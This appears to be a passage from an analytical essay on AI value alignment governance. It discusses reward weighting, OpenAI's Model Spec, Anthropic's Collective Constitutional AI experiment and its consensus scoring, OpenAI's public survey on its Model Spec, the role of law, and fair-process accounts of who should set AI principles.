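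A principle can also work as a fixed limit instead of one more reward. Suppose training gives users' approval a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. Compared with a refusal, the landlord's letter gains 5 points of approval and loses 8 points of safety. Its total rises by 1.1 (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 8), so training favours the letter. A rule that rejects any answer below a minimum safety score would reject the letter if it fell below that minimum, however much users approved of it. The limit works only as well as the model that scores safety.

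OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a similar way. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, OpenAI's own platform rules come first, followed by instructions from businesses that build on the model, instructions from users, and default guidelines. The platform rules include obeying the law and not helping with targeted political manipulation. The first version, from 2024, already included an instruction for the assistant to consider benefits and harms to a broad range of stakeholders, as quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The assistant is therefore supposed to consider non-users' interests, but OpenAI decides what those interests are.

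Publishing the principles is an advantage. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, argues that the public can understand and debate a constitution more easily than the choices of hired annotators, which nobody outside the company sees. But people can criticise a rule without having a say in it, so Anthropic and OpenAI have both experimented with asking the public for input.

### Collective Constitutional AI

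In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had members of the public write a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. The models are now obsolete, but the paper is still useful because it reports the many choices the organisers had to make.

The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match by race because the survey company didn't track it. They left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.

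The organisers then removed duplicates, nonsense, irrelevant statements and hateful or offensive ones, which left 275. This was laundering in Goodin's sense, though they had at least set their criteria in advance. One statement they removed as irrelevant was that the AI should report illegal activity, which their chatbot could not do. An assistant that can send emails could, so removing that statement today would be a decision about values.

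To choose among the remaining statements, the organisers didn't use a simple majority. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and each statement got a score called group-aware consensus:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Only statements that scored at least about 0.723 went into the constitution. Suppose group A has 650 people and group B has 350. If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.74 and is included. If 95% of A and 70% of B agree with a different statement, overall support is still 86%, but it scores 0.67 and is excluded.

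Either group can keep a statement out, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* is only partly right to call the process a kind of majority rule. If support is equal in each group, a statement needs 85% agreement with two groups and about 90% with three, so a smaller dissenting group gains power if the software treats it as a separate group.

The organisers merged similar statements by hand, so that an idea didn't gain influence just because many people had submitted it. They also reworded each statement as an instruction, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

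Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating from human raters | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The public model explained why the moon landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The public model also matched the opinions of every American political group less closely, by two to three percentage points, apparently because it more often declined to give opinions about politics.

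These results show that a company can let the public write principles without making the model worse on standard tests. They are weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely it followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted the same gap. Participants also voted on each statement separately, so nobody told the model what to do when being helpful conflicted with avoiding harm, as it does in the landlord's request.

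The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* describes another early experiment, which OpenAI paid for. The institute asked 500 Americans about divisive cases, such as a user wanting advice about abortion, and tried to identify the values participants considered wisest instead of counting votes for rules.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI had already run pilot studies when it published *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) in February. It reported a larger effort that August in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each prompt, and explained their rankings. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated three of the four answers to cover different realistic opinions.

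Participants did not read the Model Spec. To compare their views with it, OpenAI had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, read the document and rank the same answers. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

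The 80% figure compares people's judgments with one model's reading of the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. If so, its rankings may have matched people's partly because of that training rather than because of the Model Spec.

OpenAI then looked for changes that would close the gaps. In one approach, a model proposed new wording and kept whatever brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants cared about indirect signs of suicidal intent, a concern the automated approach had missed. OpenAI then reviewed all proposals internally.

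OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), two secondary accounts, report what happened to some of them.

| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Make clear that the assistant may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the politician or party, if it doesn't exploit people's characteristics to manipulate them | Adopted |
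| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted, because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until OpenAI had done more research and built safeguards |

The change that OpenAI adopted clarified an existing rule. The two changes it did not adopt would have permitted more, and many participants supported both. OpenAI said it agreed with the aim of the one on erotica.

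OpenAI's reason for refusing tailored political content is the kind that justifies overruling users, because participants judged single answers and couldn't tell from them what happens when a campaign sends a million. The evidence for the danger is mixed. Argyle et al. (2025) found in two American studies that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. This weakens the case for the restriction but doesn't refute it, since tailoring could also let a campaign tell different people contradictory things.

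The procedure is harder to defend than the decision. OpenAI chose the questions, interpreted the answers and ruled on the proposals, and it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. OpenAI itself says that such a heavily automated process may not provide enough legitimacy. It also says it is less likely to adopt changes to higher-priority rules, so the public has the least influence over the rules that can override what everyone else wants. That is probably wise for a rule against helping to make weapons, but it means that participants advised OpenAI without sharing its authority to decide.

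A follow-up from January 2026, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), collected people's criteria for a good answer to contested prompts along with their rankings. Scores based on these criteria predicted rankings that had not been used to produce them. The criteria would also help with the problem of excluded preferences. A low ranking for the wedding speech could come from clumsy writing or from disapproval of the couple, and a written criterion can reveal which. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still described the company as investing in collective alignment.

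### What the law can settle

Legislatures have a stronger claim to authority than a company's survey. In a democracy, citizens can vote legislators out, courts can review what they do, and their rules bind companies that would rather not comply. Law also protects people who never use an assistant. In England, for example, a landlord who harasses a tenant into leaving commits a crime, even if an assistant wrote the harassing letter and users rated it highly.

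However, law sets only minimum standards and does little to settle whether an answer should be warm or blunt, or how much weight frequent users should have. It also differs between countries, and some governments would use it to silence critics, so a company can obey every law and still treat people unfairly. Even laws that deal with feedback can require a company to collect it without specifying whose. Frik and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data about those systems throughout their lifetime, but that companies have little concrete guidance on how to gather users' feedback.

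The four sources work best on different questions. Users' feedback is good evidence about tone and usefulness, and law can set the outer limits on what the assistant may do. Many questions fall between these, such as how to handle satire of politicians and advice about abortion. A company has to write rules for these questions because nobody else has, and they are where consulting people who don't use the assistant seems most worthwhile.

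### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling give a general account of who may decide. They reject two common descriptions of a well-aligned AI as incomplete: that it does what its user intends, and that it is helpful, honest and harmless. Neither description specifies what an AI should do when it affects several people who want different things, or gives those people a reason to accept the result.

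Gabriel and Keeling propose that an AI should treat the claims of everyone it affects fairly. People in a diverse society disagree about what is valuable, so a company can't justify its rules to all of them by appealing to one moral theory, but it can try to justify them by the process that produced them. The right principles for an AI are therefore those a fair process would produce, and they can differ from one setting to another. Huang and colleagues, relying on an earlier paper by Gabriel, similarly hold that the process should give no party an arbitrary advantage, and that people may then accept principles they disagree with.

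This account handles the landlord's letter well. A process that includes tenants on equal terms would be unlikely to produce a principle that lets landlords trick them out of their homes. Nobody has to calculate how many points the landlord gains or prove that he is malicious. The account also explains why pooled user feedback is the wrong process here, since only one side gives feedback.

It gives less help when every claim is reasonable. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three options.

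| Ranking, best to worst | Number of people |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| A, C, B | 4 |
| B, C, A | 9 |
| C, A, B | 4 |
| C, B, A | 2 |

C wins under the Borda rule. A wins under instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers those votes. B wins under ranked pairs, which starts from the majorities in head-to-head votes and drops the narrowest one if they form a circle. All three rules treat the 23 people alike, so the principle that nobody should get an arbitrary advantage doesn't determine which rule to use, or whether someone who cares more should count for more.

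A more specific procedure can produce something like weights. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023), Weidinger and colleagues, including Gabriel, had people choose a principle for an AI that would help members of a group. People who didn't know whether they would be among the better-off or worse-off members more often chose to prioritize the worst-off. That answer is substantive, but it depends on the decision to hide people's positions from them. Someone who thinks people should vote knowing their own circumstances would use a different procedure and might get a different answer.

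Fair treatment of claims therefore rules out some principles and provides a way to choose among the rest, but it doesn't provide the weights. A defender could reply that it shouldn't, because the people who will have to live with the weights ought to choose them. The company could put the weights to a vote, but it would then need a rule for counting that vote. A legislature already has such a rule, and most citizens accept it, but a company has to make one up. Huang and colleagues set their cut-off at 0.723 because that gave the public constitution 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. This was a sensible way to make the two models comparable, but none of the 1,002 participants had voted on the cut-off.
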